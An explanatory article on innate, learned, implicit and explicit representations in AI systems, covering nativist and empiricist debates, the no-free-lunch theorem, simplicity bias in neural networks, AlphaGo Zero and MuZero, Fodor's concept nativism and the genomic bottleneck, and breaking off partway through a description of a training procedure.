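# Innate and learned, implicit and explicit representations in AI systems

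## What do innate, learned, implicit and explicit mean for a learning machine?

In artificial intelligence, a representation is an internal state of a system that carries information about something. For example, a chess program might store a number that rises when its king comes under attack, and a language model might compute a pattern of numbers that differs between masculine and feminine nouns. A representation is innate if an engineer put it there before the system received any data, and learned if the system acquired it from data. It is explicit if the rest of the system can use its information directly, and implicit if the information takes further work to extract. These are separate distinctions, and every combination of them can occur. They are easy to confuse because a rule that a programmer writes by hand is usually both innate and explicit, while what a neural network picks up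 from data is often neither.

The question of whether a representation is innate or learned came to AI from a much older argument about human minds. It is also a practical question, because an engineer has to decide how much to write in by hand and how much to leave to data. Whether a representation is implicit or explicit matters most to anyone who wants to examine a trained system to find out what it has learned.

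### Weights, activations and training

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, and a neural network is a calculation. Numbers go in (the brightness of each pixel in a picture, or a list of numbers for each word or word fragment in a text), pass through a series of layers, and come out as an answer. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own set of multipliers, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function, such as replacing anything negative with zero. In symbols,

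h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is an offset that counts as one more weight, f is the fixed function, and the result h is the unit's activation.

The weights come from training. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) describe the standard procedure in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. The weights start at initial values, usually random. The network then receives an example of its task, and the training program adjusts every weight a little so that the network would do slightly better on that example. After many such adjustments, the network performs the task. A language model's task is to predict the next fragment of a text, and the first and largest training run of this kind, on general text, is called pretraining. The number of weights ranges from millions to over a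 trillion, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

After training, a model's weights stay fixed, while its activations are computed anew for each input. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the AI researcher Karpathy likened what the weights hold to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and what the activations hold to working memory. Patel compared their storage in Llama 3, a model trained on about 15 trillion text fragments. The 70-billion-weight version has room in its weights for about 0.07 bits per fragment of training text, but it stores about 320 kilobytes of activations for each fragment of the text it is processing, roughly 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage space, not how much of it the model puts to use, but the difference is consistent with Karpathy's observation that a model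 answers questions about a book far better when the chapter is pasted into its prompt.

### Carrying information, and laying it out

A state can carry information about something without representing it in any interesting sense. The pixels of a photograph carry information about whether there is a cat in it, but nobody would say the camera represents cats. So researchers often also require that the next stage of the system could use the information, or that it does use it. If it does, changing the state should change what the system does. Two people can disagree about what a network "represents" simply because one counts any state that carries the information and the other uses a stricter definition.

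In the sense most common in work on neural networks, a state represents something explicitly if the next stage can read it in one simple step, usually a weighted sum, since that is what the next layer computes anyway. Information that is present but takes more computation to read is implicit. For example, suppose two activations, x and y, are each either 0 or 1. Their values determine whether they match, but no weighted sum can read this. A score px + qy + c would have to be positive for (0,0) and (1,1) and negative for (0,1) and (1,0). That is impossible, because the two positive scores and the two negative scores would both add up to p + q + 2c. A further layer can compute whether x and y match and put the result in a separate activation, which makes the information explicit from there on.

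Some knowledge is tacit, meaning that it lies in how a system works rather than in any of its states. A pocket calculator, for example, always gives the same answer for 3 + 5 as for 5 + 3, but nothing in its memory represents the principle that order makes no difference to a sum.

### Nativists and empiricists

The debate over whether knowledge is innate or learned is usually traced to Plato, whose Socrates leads an untaught slave boy to a theorem of geometry by questions alone and concludes that the boy already had the knowledge. Two thousand years later, John Locke compared the mind before experience to white paper. Leibniz replied that it was more like a block of marble whose veins already mark out a figure of Hercules. *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that Leibniz also suggested that part of what is inborn might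 consist of ways of thinking and reasoning without corresponding ideas, which would make some knowledge both innate and tacit.

The modern revival of nativism began with the linguist Noam Chomsky in the 1950s and 1960s. He pointed out that the grammar of a human language is very complicated, yet children master it quickly, with little instruction and from patchy samples of speech. Different children hear different samples and still end up with the same grammar. Chomsky concluded that they must start with some information about what grammars are like. Arguments that infer something innate from how little evidence learners receive are called "poverty of the stimulus" arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* (2012) credits them with shifting the burden of proof to empiricists, who now had to produce a general learning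 theory powerful enough to work without innate information.

The empiricist hope has been part of AI from the start. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. He guessed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets."

Locke's paper is blank only of ideas, as the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2023) points out in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*. Locke assumed that people are born with memory and the ability to combine and compare whatever comes in. Nativists, in turn, do not deny learning. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *5 myths about learning and innateness*, describes an animal that eats something, falls ill soon afterwards and avoids the taste for a long time. The animal learned to avoid that particular taste using an innate mechanism for learning this kind of aversion.

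If everyone accepts both learning and some innate structure, the disagreement must be about what kind of structure is innate. Robert Long's *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence* (2024) draws a distinction that applies to both people and machines. A nativist system starts with domain-specific features, which are suited to a particular subject matter, while an empiricist system starts with only domain-general ones. Buckner illustrates the difference with an inborn fly detector that controls only the darting of a tongue and an inborn memory that can store any experience. In AI, a program that starts with a model of solid bodies and how they collide would be closer to the fly detector, and a network with random weights that can take text, sound or pictures would be closer to the memory.

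The line between nativism and empiricism is blurry in the middle because it depends on what one counts as a single subject matter. A built-in concept of disease covers less than a built-in concept of object, which covers less than a capacity to form categories. Buckner therefore treats the two positions as ranges on one continuum, where one observer's "slightly nativist" is another's "mostly empiricist". Some psychologists hold that infants have core knowledge, a handful of basic systems for things like objects, number, space and agents. These psychologists count as nativists even though their list is short and its items are broad.

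### Marcus's four variables

A sharper way to ask what a particular machine starts with comes from Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper he wrote against the claim that the game-playing program AlphaZero began from a blank slate. He writes cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e).

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate representational formats, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. The first three may be domain-specific or general. In a neural network, a would include the rule that adjusts the weights during training, and r would include the choice to represent an input as a grid of pixels or a sequence of word fragments. Marcus also includes the board and rules of a game in r when programmers supply them. His closest example of k is a procedure in a Go program that exploits the board's symmetry under rotation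 and reflection, which he calls arguably a mixture of algorithm and knowledge. He also lists choices that engineers make before training but rarely describe as innate, including the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, and what the inputs and outputs represent.

In this scheme, a true blank slate would have k and r equal to zero and only a bare minimum of a, such as an operation that adjusts weights in response to reward. Everything else would come from e. Marcus attributes roughly this view to Locke, and reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (neural networks with many layers), took a similar position in their October 2017 debate. Marcus had proposed ten candidates for innate machinery in AI, including representations of objects, a way to represent sets and places, and causality. LeCun held that none needed to be innate.

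Buckner considers the scheme unfair to empiricists. He argues that no important empiricist believed the mind starts with almost nothing in it, since a mind without any structure would learn no more from experience than a rock does. This seems historically right, and it means that a machine with a rich a and an empty k is consistent with Locke's empiricism. The equation is still useful as a checklist for asking which terms people mean when they say that a system "starts from scratch", since they seldom mean all of them.

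Its weakness is that the categories the letters stand for cannot always be separated. Marcus himself assigns one component of AlphaZero, the search through a tree of possible moves, partly to a and partly to r. The categories are even harder to separate in a network that has already had some training, because the same weights hold both the knowledge and the procedures for using it.

### Innate with respect to what?

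Marcus's equation also doesn't specify when learning begins. He uses "innate" to mean acquired independently of learning, one of more than two dozen senses that philosophers have counted. That would be enough for a machine with a single training run, but current systems go through several learning processes in succession, each starting from the output of the last. The only workable definition is therefore that something is innate with respect to a given learning process if it is present before that process begins.

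A user might tell a language model that a "dax" is a small red cup with no handle, then ask whether a dax would suit someone with a weak grip. The model can use the new word straight away. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it changes no weights; the new information exists only in the activations and is lost when the conversation ends. The model's English grammar and whatever it has picked up about cups were in the weights before the user typed anything. The grammar is therefore innate with respect to the conversation but learned with respect to pretraining, which began with random numbers. Whether it is innate has no answer until we specify which of these processes we mean.

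A network's starting weights can themselves be learned from data. McCoy and Griffiths trained a network on a large number of small artificial languages, adjusting its starting weights after each so that it would learn the next from fewer examples. They then tested it on 56 new languages. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as a symbolic learner with the right assumptions programmed in, while the practised network came close to the symbolic learner. The two networks had the same layout and learning procedure and differed only in their initial weights. The practised network's advantage was therefore innate with respect to each new language, even though it came from data. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It describes a search for computer programs whose output makes good practice material for a model before it is trained on human text.

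### Does pretraining resemble evolution or growing up?

Pretraining can be compared to different parts of a person's history. Karpathy compares it to evolution, calling it "crappy evolution". A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, too soon to have learned how by trial and error, so evolution must have supplied the ability. Nobody can rerun evolution on a computer, but training a model to imitate documents on the internet is a practical way to reach a starting point with a lot already built in.

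Patel objected that evolution and pretraining produce different things. The human genome is about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, whereas a trained model's weights specify the whole network. He argued that people therefore mostly inherit a way of learning, while pretraining mostly produces knowledge. Karpathy granted the point about compression, but answered that pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds the internal machinery for in-context learning, which is a way of learning. He would like to remove much of the factual knowledge and keep that machinery.

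Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that pretraining falls somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning. It uses trillions of words, far more than any person hears, and starts from random weights, which no brain does. He placed in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

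Language illustrates Patel's difference. Evolution gave humans the ability to learn any language, whereas pretraining gives a model particular languages, along with much of what people have written in them. This difference weakens the argument, noted in *Towards a neural architecture of language* (2022), that the enormous amount of training data GPT models use could be excused because pretraining supplies what evolution supplied to humans.

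*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) provides some experimental evidence for the evolutionary comparison. It likens training the weights to genetic evolution, and in-context learning to plasticity, the capacity of one genotype to develop differently in different surroundings. Biologists expect plasticity where the environment keeps changing and gives reliable cues, and fixed traits where the environment is stable. To test whether networks follow the same pattern, Ku and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on images of 1,623 kinds of handwritten characters. Each kind had a hidden label, 0 or 1. Every prompt contained two labelled images, one showing the same character as the test image, so the network could either copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its weights.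 The researchers varied how often the hidden labels flipped during training and how often the labels in the prompt were correct.

To find out which method a network had come to rely on, they gave it prompts whose labels came from a different task and measured its error against both possible answers. Their score,

S = E_weights / (E_context + E_weights),

is close to 1 if the network follows the prompt and close to 0 if it follows its weights. The results mostly matched the biology. Stable labels pushed networks towards their weights, and changing labels with trustworthy prompts pushed them towards the prompt; a second task, with curves in place of characters, gave the same broad picture. There was one clear departure. If the prompts were always correct, networks went on copying from them even when the hidden labels never changed, whereas biologists expect a useless and costly plasticity to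 disappear. Ku and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may cost a network almost nothing to keep, or that memorising all the labels may simply be too expensive to learn.

This is good evidence that slow and fast learning trade off in networks much as they do in living things, but weaker evidence for a parallel with evolution in particular, because any learner with a slow process and a fast one would benefit from storing what stays the same and looking up what changes. A person's long-term and short-term memory might show the same pattern.

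A dispute about what counts as "learning" underlies this debate. According to the 2012 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, empiricists might have claimed evolution as support for their view by treating it as learning from the experience of one's ancestors. Long regards evolution as a compelling argument against nativism, presumably because it produced human minds without starting from any domain-specific machinery. Marcus disagrees. He writes that if evolution counts as learning, then so does every change over time, and we might as well say that rock formations learned their shape. He seems to be right that calling evolution "learning" doesn't settle the dispute, because a creature that inherits a fear of heights has it before its own experience begins, whatever process produced it.

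Whether pretraining is compared to childhood or to evolution affects what we can infer about children from a fluent language model. Someone who concludes from such a model that children need no inborn grammar is assuming that pretraining corresponds to childhood. If it corresponds to evolution instead, the model's fluency is compatible with a rich inborn endowment in the child. Patel's and Amodei's points both suggest that neither comparison is close enough to support a conclusion about inborn grammar on its own.

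### One piece of knowledge, four ways

Origin and form are independent, which is easiest to see when the content is held fixed. One example is the knowledge that an object keeps its identity when it moves, so a cup on the left of a picture is still a cup after somebody slides it to the right. A machine can have this knowledge in at least four ways.

| | Innate | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Tacit** | Convolution with pooling | A plain network after practice on shifted pictures |
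| **Explicit** | A rule that a programmer wrote | A direction in the activations that encodes position apart from identity |

In convolution, a network applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. For example, if the picture is a single row of pixels, 0 1 2 1 0 0 0 0, and the weights are (1, 2, 1), the result is 1×1 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 6 where the weights line up with the bump, and lower everywhere else. If the bump moves three places to the right, the 6 moves with it. Pooling then takes the largest result over all positions, which is 6 in both cases, so the next layer receives the same number wherever the bump is. Marcus describes convolution as a way to build this insensitivity to position into a network innately. The network contains no explicit statement of the principle, which holds for random weights as well as trained ones.

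A programmer could instead write the principle down as a rule that if a shape in one picture is a shifted copy of a shape in the last, it keeps its name. Other parts of the program can look the rule up, and the programmer can print it or delete it. A more ambitious rule would track the individual cup, not just its kind. One candidate is the principle that objects follow continuous paths through space and time and do not vanish in one place and reappear in another. Cain's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* describes this principle in its account of core knowledge, as one that the psychologist Susan Carey takes to be innate in infants.

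A plain network has separate weights for every location and no rule that they must match. Before training, it treats a cup on the left and a cup on the right as unrelated patterns. After training on thousands of pictures of cups, shoes and lamps in every position, it gives the same answer wherever the cup is. As in the convolutional case, nothing in the network needs to represent the principle that position doesn't matter. But here the consistency across positions was learned from the data, and it may fail for a shape that appeared in only one corner of the training pictures.

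The last case is a network that has learned to represent position and identity separately. Suppose its activations for a picture are always close to u + p·d, where u is a list of numbers that depends only on which object it is, p is how far to the right the object lies, and d is a fixed list of numbers, or direction. Moving the cup sideways then changes only p. If the u's do not themselves vary along d, one weighted sum of the activations gives the position and others give the identity. A researcher could confirm this with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum fitted to predict some property from a network's activations. The network explicitly represents which object it is and where it is. The general principle that identity stays the same when position changes is stated outright in the programmer's rule, but here it shows only in how the activations are arranged.

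## Can any learner start from nothing?

A learner with no preferences could memorise its examples, but it would have no basis for choosing an answer in a case it had not seen. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one generalisation when the data allow several. A well-known theorem shows that every learner needs one, though people often take the theorem to prove more than that.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

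Suppose a machine has to learn a yes/no rule about strings of three bits. A rule gives each of the eight possible strings a 1 (yes) or a 0 (no), so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The machine sees the right answer for six of the strings.

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 101 | 110 | 100 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ? | ? |

Four of the 256 rules fit all six answers. For the two missing inputs, 100 and 111, they give 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1. Most people would guess that the answer is 1 whenever at least two of the bits are 1, which gives 0 for 100 and 1 for 111. This guess gets 1, 2, 0 and 1 of the two missing answers right under the four rules, in that order. The average is one out of two, the same as for a coin toss. Every other guess has the same average, because for each missing input, two of the four rules give 1 and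 the other two give 0.

David Wolpert proved the general no free lunch theorem in 1996. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, state it for yes/no problems. Averaged over all possible problems, every learner correctly answers half of the examples it has not seen. Even a learner built to choose the less plausible answer would do as well as any other on this average.

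The result depends on averaging over all 256 rules with equal weight, which is equivalent to assuming that a fair coin toss decided each of the eight answers. Six tosses carry no information about the seventh, so no learner can predict it. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) objects that the assumption of equal weights already implies that training data give no evidence about unseen cases.

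Real data don't look like coin tosses. One measure of the difference is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list itself. Short programs are so few that at most 1 string in 512 has a program 10 or more bits shorter than itself. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on image collections and tables of data, then used the networks to compress the correct labels, counting the compressed weights and the decompression code as part of the file. For most of the datasets, the file was much smaller than a plain list of the labels, which would be extremely unlikely if the labels were random.

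A learner that prefers simple rules can therefore do well on real problems, and there is a guarantee to go with this. If n is the number of training examples and K is the length in bits of the shortest self-contained description of the trained network, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

provided the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. For example, if a network compresses to 1,000 bits and trains on 50,000 examples, its test error will exceed its training error by at most 8.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of weights matters only through K.

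Marcus rightly cites Wolpert's theorem to show that the innate algorithms in his four-variable scheme can't be zero. But a preference for simplicity isn't specific to any subject matter, so the theorem doesn't imply that every kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner, a stronger conclusion that people also draw and that would favour nativism. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by turning rows of tables about things like airline delays into small pictures, one pixel per column, and giving them to convolutional networks designed for vision. The networks did well even though convolution treats neighbouring pixels as related, which makes no sense for such tables. A mathematical guarantee based on simplicity accounts for most of their performance.

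### Untrained networks already prefer simple rules

A network's bias can come from its architecture (the arrangement of its layers and the fixed function in each unit), its initial weights, or its training algorithm, usually gradient descent, which adjusts the weights little by little. Modern networks have far more weights than they need to fit their training data, so a vast number of weight settings fit that data perfectly but give different outputs for other inputs, as the four rules above do.

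Researchers study what the architecture contributes by leaving out the training. They draw weights at random and look at which function the network computes. An early paper of this kind is *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), whose title states its thesis.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, worked with strings of seven bits. These give 128 inputs and about 3 × 10³⁸ possible rules. They drew weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times, and simple rules came up far more often than complicated ones. The probability of a rule f stayed below roughly

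P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an estimate of the rule's complexity and a and b are constants.

To test whether this preference was responsible for good generalisation, they weakened it by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. They trained networks on 64 of the inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. When the correct rule was simple, networks with the weaker preference did much worse. When it was very complicated, all the networks did badly. A learner that picked at random from the 2⁶⁴ rules that fit the training data did no better than chance, as in the three-bit case.

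Even the weakened networks made the simplest rules about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average rule. This was still too little because the number of rules roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity. To offset this, a network has to make each rule about half as likely with every extra bit. The networks with the stronger preference did this, but in the weakened ones the complicated rules were together more probable than the simple ones because there were so many more of them.

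Why random weights favour simple functions is less clear. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) points out that the bound above explains why any bias should be towards simple functions, but not why there is a bias. Part of the reason may be that complicated functions need precisely adjusted weights, which random draws seldom produce. The bias also doesn't extend to every function with a short description. According to *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018), random deep networks tend to compute functions whose output stays the same under large changes to the input. "Is the number of 1s odd?" is a very short rule, but its answer changes whenever a single bit does.

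Language models have a similar preference before training. Goldblum and colleagues used copies of GPT-2 with random weights to generate sequences of ten binary symbols. Repetitive sequences were exponentially more common than irregular ones, and training on text made the preference stronger.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found that whether neural networks favour simple functions depends on their components. They fed a grid of points into untrained networks and measured how rapidly the output varied across the grid. Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, almost all computed smooth, slowly varying functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With other unit functions, such as sines, the output became much more complicated as depth or weight size grew. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer, and residual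 connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also helped to keep functions simple. Both are common in modern networks. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between slow and rapid variation. Its untrained output looked like white noise, and although gradient descent could train it, it was practically useless.

Engineers have settled, perhaps unintentionally, on components that give a network a useful preference. Marcus complains that people don't count this kind of innate structure.

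### Does the bias come from the architecture or from training?

If random networks are already biased towards simplicity, gradient descent may not be needed to explain why trained networks generalise. Chiang and colleagues proposed this in 2022 as the "volume hypothesis". It holds that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more of the space of possible weights than those that don't, so almost any method would find one. They compared gradient descent with "guess and check", which draws random weights until a network fits the data, and reported similar accuracy.

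Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to a poor choice of initial weights. They trained networks to tell handwritten 0s from 7s using 16 images. With Chiang's initial weights, gradient descent reached 83.6% on new images and guess and check 82.8%. With standard initial weights, guess and check hardly changed but gradient descent reached 96.3%, so gradient descent was finding unusually good solutions.

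Guess and check is too slow to show what happens with more than a few dozen images. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) handled more data with a method from physics. A program wanders through the possible weight settings, steering away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often, and so estimates how many settings give each combination. To make this feasible, they allowed each weight only two values, and some runs still took more than three weeks. For their basic network on ten kinds of handwritten digit, a typical random setting that fitted the training data compared with gradient descent as follows:

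| Training images | Typical random setting | Gradient descent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap shrank in most of Pakman and colleagues' comparisons, and they conclude that the training algorithm matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data grow. The claim about architecture calls for caution, because a gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both scores approach 100%. The ratio of errors grew on the digits, where the random settings made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On pictures of clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

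Results on network size also conflict. Peleg and Hein found that widening the layers helped gradient descent but not guess and check, and that extra depth hurt both. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that guess and check gets worse with width and better with depth in a simplified mathematical model of a network. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, wider networks generally did better even with random settings.

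The training algorithm can remove a bias. In some simplified networks, ordinary gradient descent learns the solution one component at a time, which favours simple solutions. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that a simplified version of Muon, a newer training algorithm, removes this tendency. Initial weights can matter too. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks that relied entirely on a simple cue and ignored more complicated ones. Making their random initial weights ten times larger or smaller did not help, but starting them partway towards a network that already used the complicated cues reduced the problem somewhat.

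How much the architecture, the initial weights and the training algorithm each contribute is therefore unsettled, and probably differs from one network to another. Whatever the answer, a network doesn't start from nothing, because all three are in place before the first example arrives.

### How blank was AlphaGo Zero?

The best-known claim that a machine started from nothing is about AlphaGo Zero, a system for playing the board game Go that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned by playing against itself and beat earlier versions that had studied human games. The paper, "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge", described the system as "starting *tabula rasa*", Latin for a blank slate. Its successor, AlphaZero, also mastered chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

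Marcus replied with a list of what the programmers had supplied:

- the rules of the game and the layout of the board
- Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores moves and countermoves and keeps statistics on how they turn out
- convolutional layers, which recognise a pattern of stones wherever it appears on the board
- in AlphaGo Zero, a way of exploiting the fact that a Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected

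DeepMind left out the last of these for chess, where it would do harm, and Marcus observes that making this choice required human knowledge. He adds that people learn new games without having any game's rules built in, whereas AlphaZero would need retraining even for a board of a different size.

The list is accurate, and DeepMind's paper partly concedes this by claiming that AlphaGo Zero was given no knowledge "beyond basic rules". "Tabula rasa" is therefore a poor name for the result, though it is remarkable that AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength without any initial knowledge of how to play well.

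Marcus also argues, with less evidence, that the built-in parts explain AlphaGo Zero's success. He compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had no built-in rules or tree search. He suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari system on Go and that it failed, but he has no evidence of such a test.

DeepMind later removed one item from his list. Its MuZero system, announced in 2019, still searches a tree of moves but isn't given the rules that determine where a move leads. Instead, it trains a network to predict, from an internal state and a candidate move, the next internal state, the reward and the likely outcome. MuZero matched or exceeded AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and the same algorithm learned 57 Atari games. The software running each board game still supplied the legal moves in the current position and reported the winner, as a referee would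 for a human beginner.

This answers Marcus's complaint that such systems couldn't learn the rules. It also counts against his prediction that a system for both board games and video games would probably need more innate machinery than a system for either kind alone, since MuZero needed less knowledge of particular games than AlphaZero. MuZero is therefore more empiricist than AlphaZero, but it still has built-in tree search and convolution, which work for many games and which Marcus considered the two most important components.

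### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a new concept

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought far more than this must be innate. He argued that people are born with nearly every concept that a single word expresses, including CARBURETTOR. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) follows his argument through its 1975, 1981 and 2008 versions.

Fodor started from the claim that learning a concept means forming hypotheses and testing them. Suppose an experimenter uses a made-up word for anything that is small or red, and a volunteer has to work out what it means. She must at some point consider the hypothesis "it applies to things that are small or red", which requires already having the concepts SMALL, RED and OR. Testing the hypothesis changes what she believes about the word but doesn't supply those concepts. So she can't learn a concept this way if it can't be assembled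 from others, because she would need the concept itself to state the hypothesis.

In 1981 Fodor added that hardly any everyday concepts can be assembled from others, since attempts to define ordinary words nearly always fail. This implies that nearly all of them are innate, though experience may have to trigger them. He admitted at the time that he was not convinced himself. By 2008 he held that nobody can learn even GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, because anyone who can consider the hypothesis already has the concept.

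The argument also applies to machines. A network's architecture determines which functions it can compute, and training only selects among them by adjusting the weights. Similarly, the three-bit learner had all 256 rules available before it saw any data.

Many critics found the conclusion absurd. Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have prepared people for every future invention, which is a good reason to doubt the conclusion but doesn't show where the argument goes wrong. Susan Carey proposed that children build number concepts by drawing an analogy between the list of counting words and small sets of objects. Georges Rey replied that children who can do this must already have been able to express those concepts, and that they gain only the ability to use them. Michael Deigan came closer to finding the mistake by pointing out that a learner that generates its hypotheses at random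 may be unable to return to a particular one until it has found it once and labeled it. In that case, being able to express a concept in principle is not enough for having it.

Rule and Piantadosi generalise this point by arguing that people are Turing-universal, meaning that with enough time and memory they can carry out any computation a computer can. If concepts are computations, people cannot gain any more expressive power, so learning a concept must be something other than gaining expressive power.

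Real minds also have limited memory. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at once. It can't directly express a concept that needs six. But if it first combines three of the symbols into a unit with its own name, and then does the same with the other three, it can express the concept with two symbols.

Their main proposal is that having a concept is a matter of degree. If specifying a concept c takes T(c) bits of information in total, and a learner still needs R(c) of them from outside, then

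degree of possession = T(c) − R(c).

Rule and Piantadosi illustrate this with word processors. The text of *The Hobbit* contains about 587,000 bits. An ordinary word processor can express the book, but the typist has to supply nearly all the information. If a program has 19 unlabelled buttons, one per chapter, the typist supplies only the order of the chapters, which is log₂(19!) or about 57 bits. With a button for each of the book's roughly 4,850 sentences, the order takes about 52,400 bits, so the program contains about 91% of the book's information. (Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and 94%, but they seem to have used a natural logarithm.) All these programs can express the same texts, but they contain very different amounts of *The Hobbit*.

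By the same measure, the three-bit learner needs 8 bits to pick one rule out of 256. Each answer supplies one bit, so after six examples a learner without any bias has 6 bits and lacks the 2 it needs for the remaining inputs. Inductive bias supplies some of the bits in advance. Picking one rule for seven-bit inputs takes 128 bits if all the rules are equally likely. If a network makes the simplest rules 10²⁵ times more probable than average, and the correct rule is one of them, the network has about 83 of those bits before it sees an example.

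A defender of Fodor could object that Rule and Piantadosi count a change in belief as partial acquisition of a concept, whereas Fodor distinguished acquiring a concept from coming to believe that it applies. Rule and Piantadosi accept that they count it this way, since on their account anything that makes a concept easier to pick out increases a learner's possession of it. The stricter alternative is Rey's reading of Fodor, on which people innately possess every concept they could ever come to express. Carey objected that this makes possession an empty notion, because even the most committed empiricist would then agree that all concepts are innate. Rule and Piantadosi agree with her, though they doubt that Fodor consistently held the view Rey describes. Her objection seems right, because a dispute about what is innate should concern something the two sides disagree about.

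Their claim about universality applies less well to AI systems. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each input and can take in only a limited amount of text, so it isn't Turing-universal. Smaller systems have stricter limits. A single unit can't learn to detect whether two bits match, however many examples it sees, because no setting of its weights would detect this. Fodor was right that training can't take a system beyond what its design can express. But a large image network can express a cat detector from the start, because some setting of its weights would detect cats, yet it can't tell cats from other objects until training finds such a setting.

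## How can knowledge be given to a network before it learns?

Training is one way to find a good setting of the weights, but many animals, like Karpathy's newborn zebra, don't have time for it. Spiders start life ready to hunt. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring present at birth. One of his better examples is the deer mouse, whose closely related species dig burrows that differ a lot in length and complexity. Pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents, so they can't have learned the design from the mother who raised them.

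Engineers have tried to do something similar for neural networks in two quite different ways. They can give a network the ability to do a task, or they can give it starting weights from which it learns new tasks quickly.

### Why a genome can't list the connections

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so there are about 90,000 possible connections between them. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, which is more than enough to specify every connection separately. Humans are in a very different position. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, put the human genome at about 10⁹ bits and the cortex at about 10¹⁰ neurons, whose connections would take at least 10¹⁵ bits to list. The genome is too small by a factor of about a million. (Patel's more generous figure of three gigabytes would still leave it short by a factor of about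 40,000.)

The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain. Some rules are very short, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which specifies a grid of any size. But a grid can't perform a specific skill such as hunting, and it isn't obvious that a short rule can produce a circuit that can.

People draw opposite conclusions from this arithmetic. Patel took the small genome as a sign that humans inherit mainly a way of learning. Zador, a co-author of the 2024 paper, thinks evolution has compressed a great deal of innate behaviour into the genome, whose limited capacity he calls the genomic bottleneck. The bit count can't show who is right, because it limits only how much arbitrary detail a genome can specify. How much useful behaviour a short description can produce has to be tested.

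### The genomic bottleneck algorithm

Shuvaev and colleagues tested it with two networks. The large p-network (p for phenotype) does the task. The small g-network (g for genome) takes the labels of two neurons in the p-network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running the g-network on every pair of connected neurons produces all the p-network's weights.

The p-network for recognising handwritten digits had 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 picture), 800 middle units and 10 outputs, with 636,010 adjustable numbers in total. Every neuron had a label of ten binary digits. A pixel's label gave its two coordinates, while the middle units were numbered from 1 to 800. The g-network took in two neurons' labels, or 20 binary digits, and returned a single number. In one version, the "genome" contained 1,973 numbers, 322 times fewer than the network it described.

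The training went in rounds:

1. The p-network starts from random weights and trains on 10,000 pictures.
2. The g-network trains to reproduce the resulting weights from the neurons' labels.
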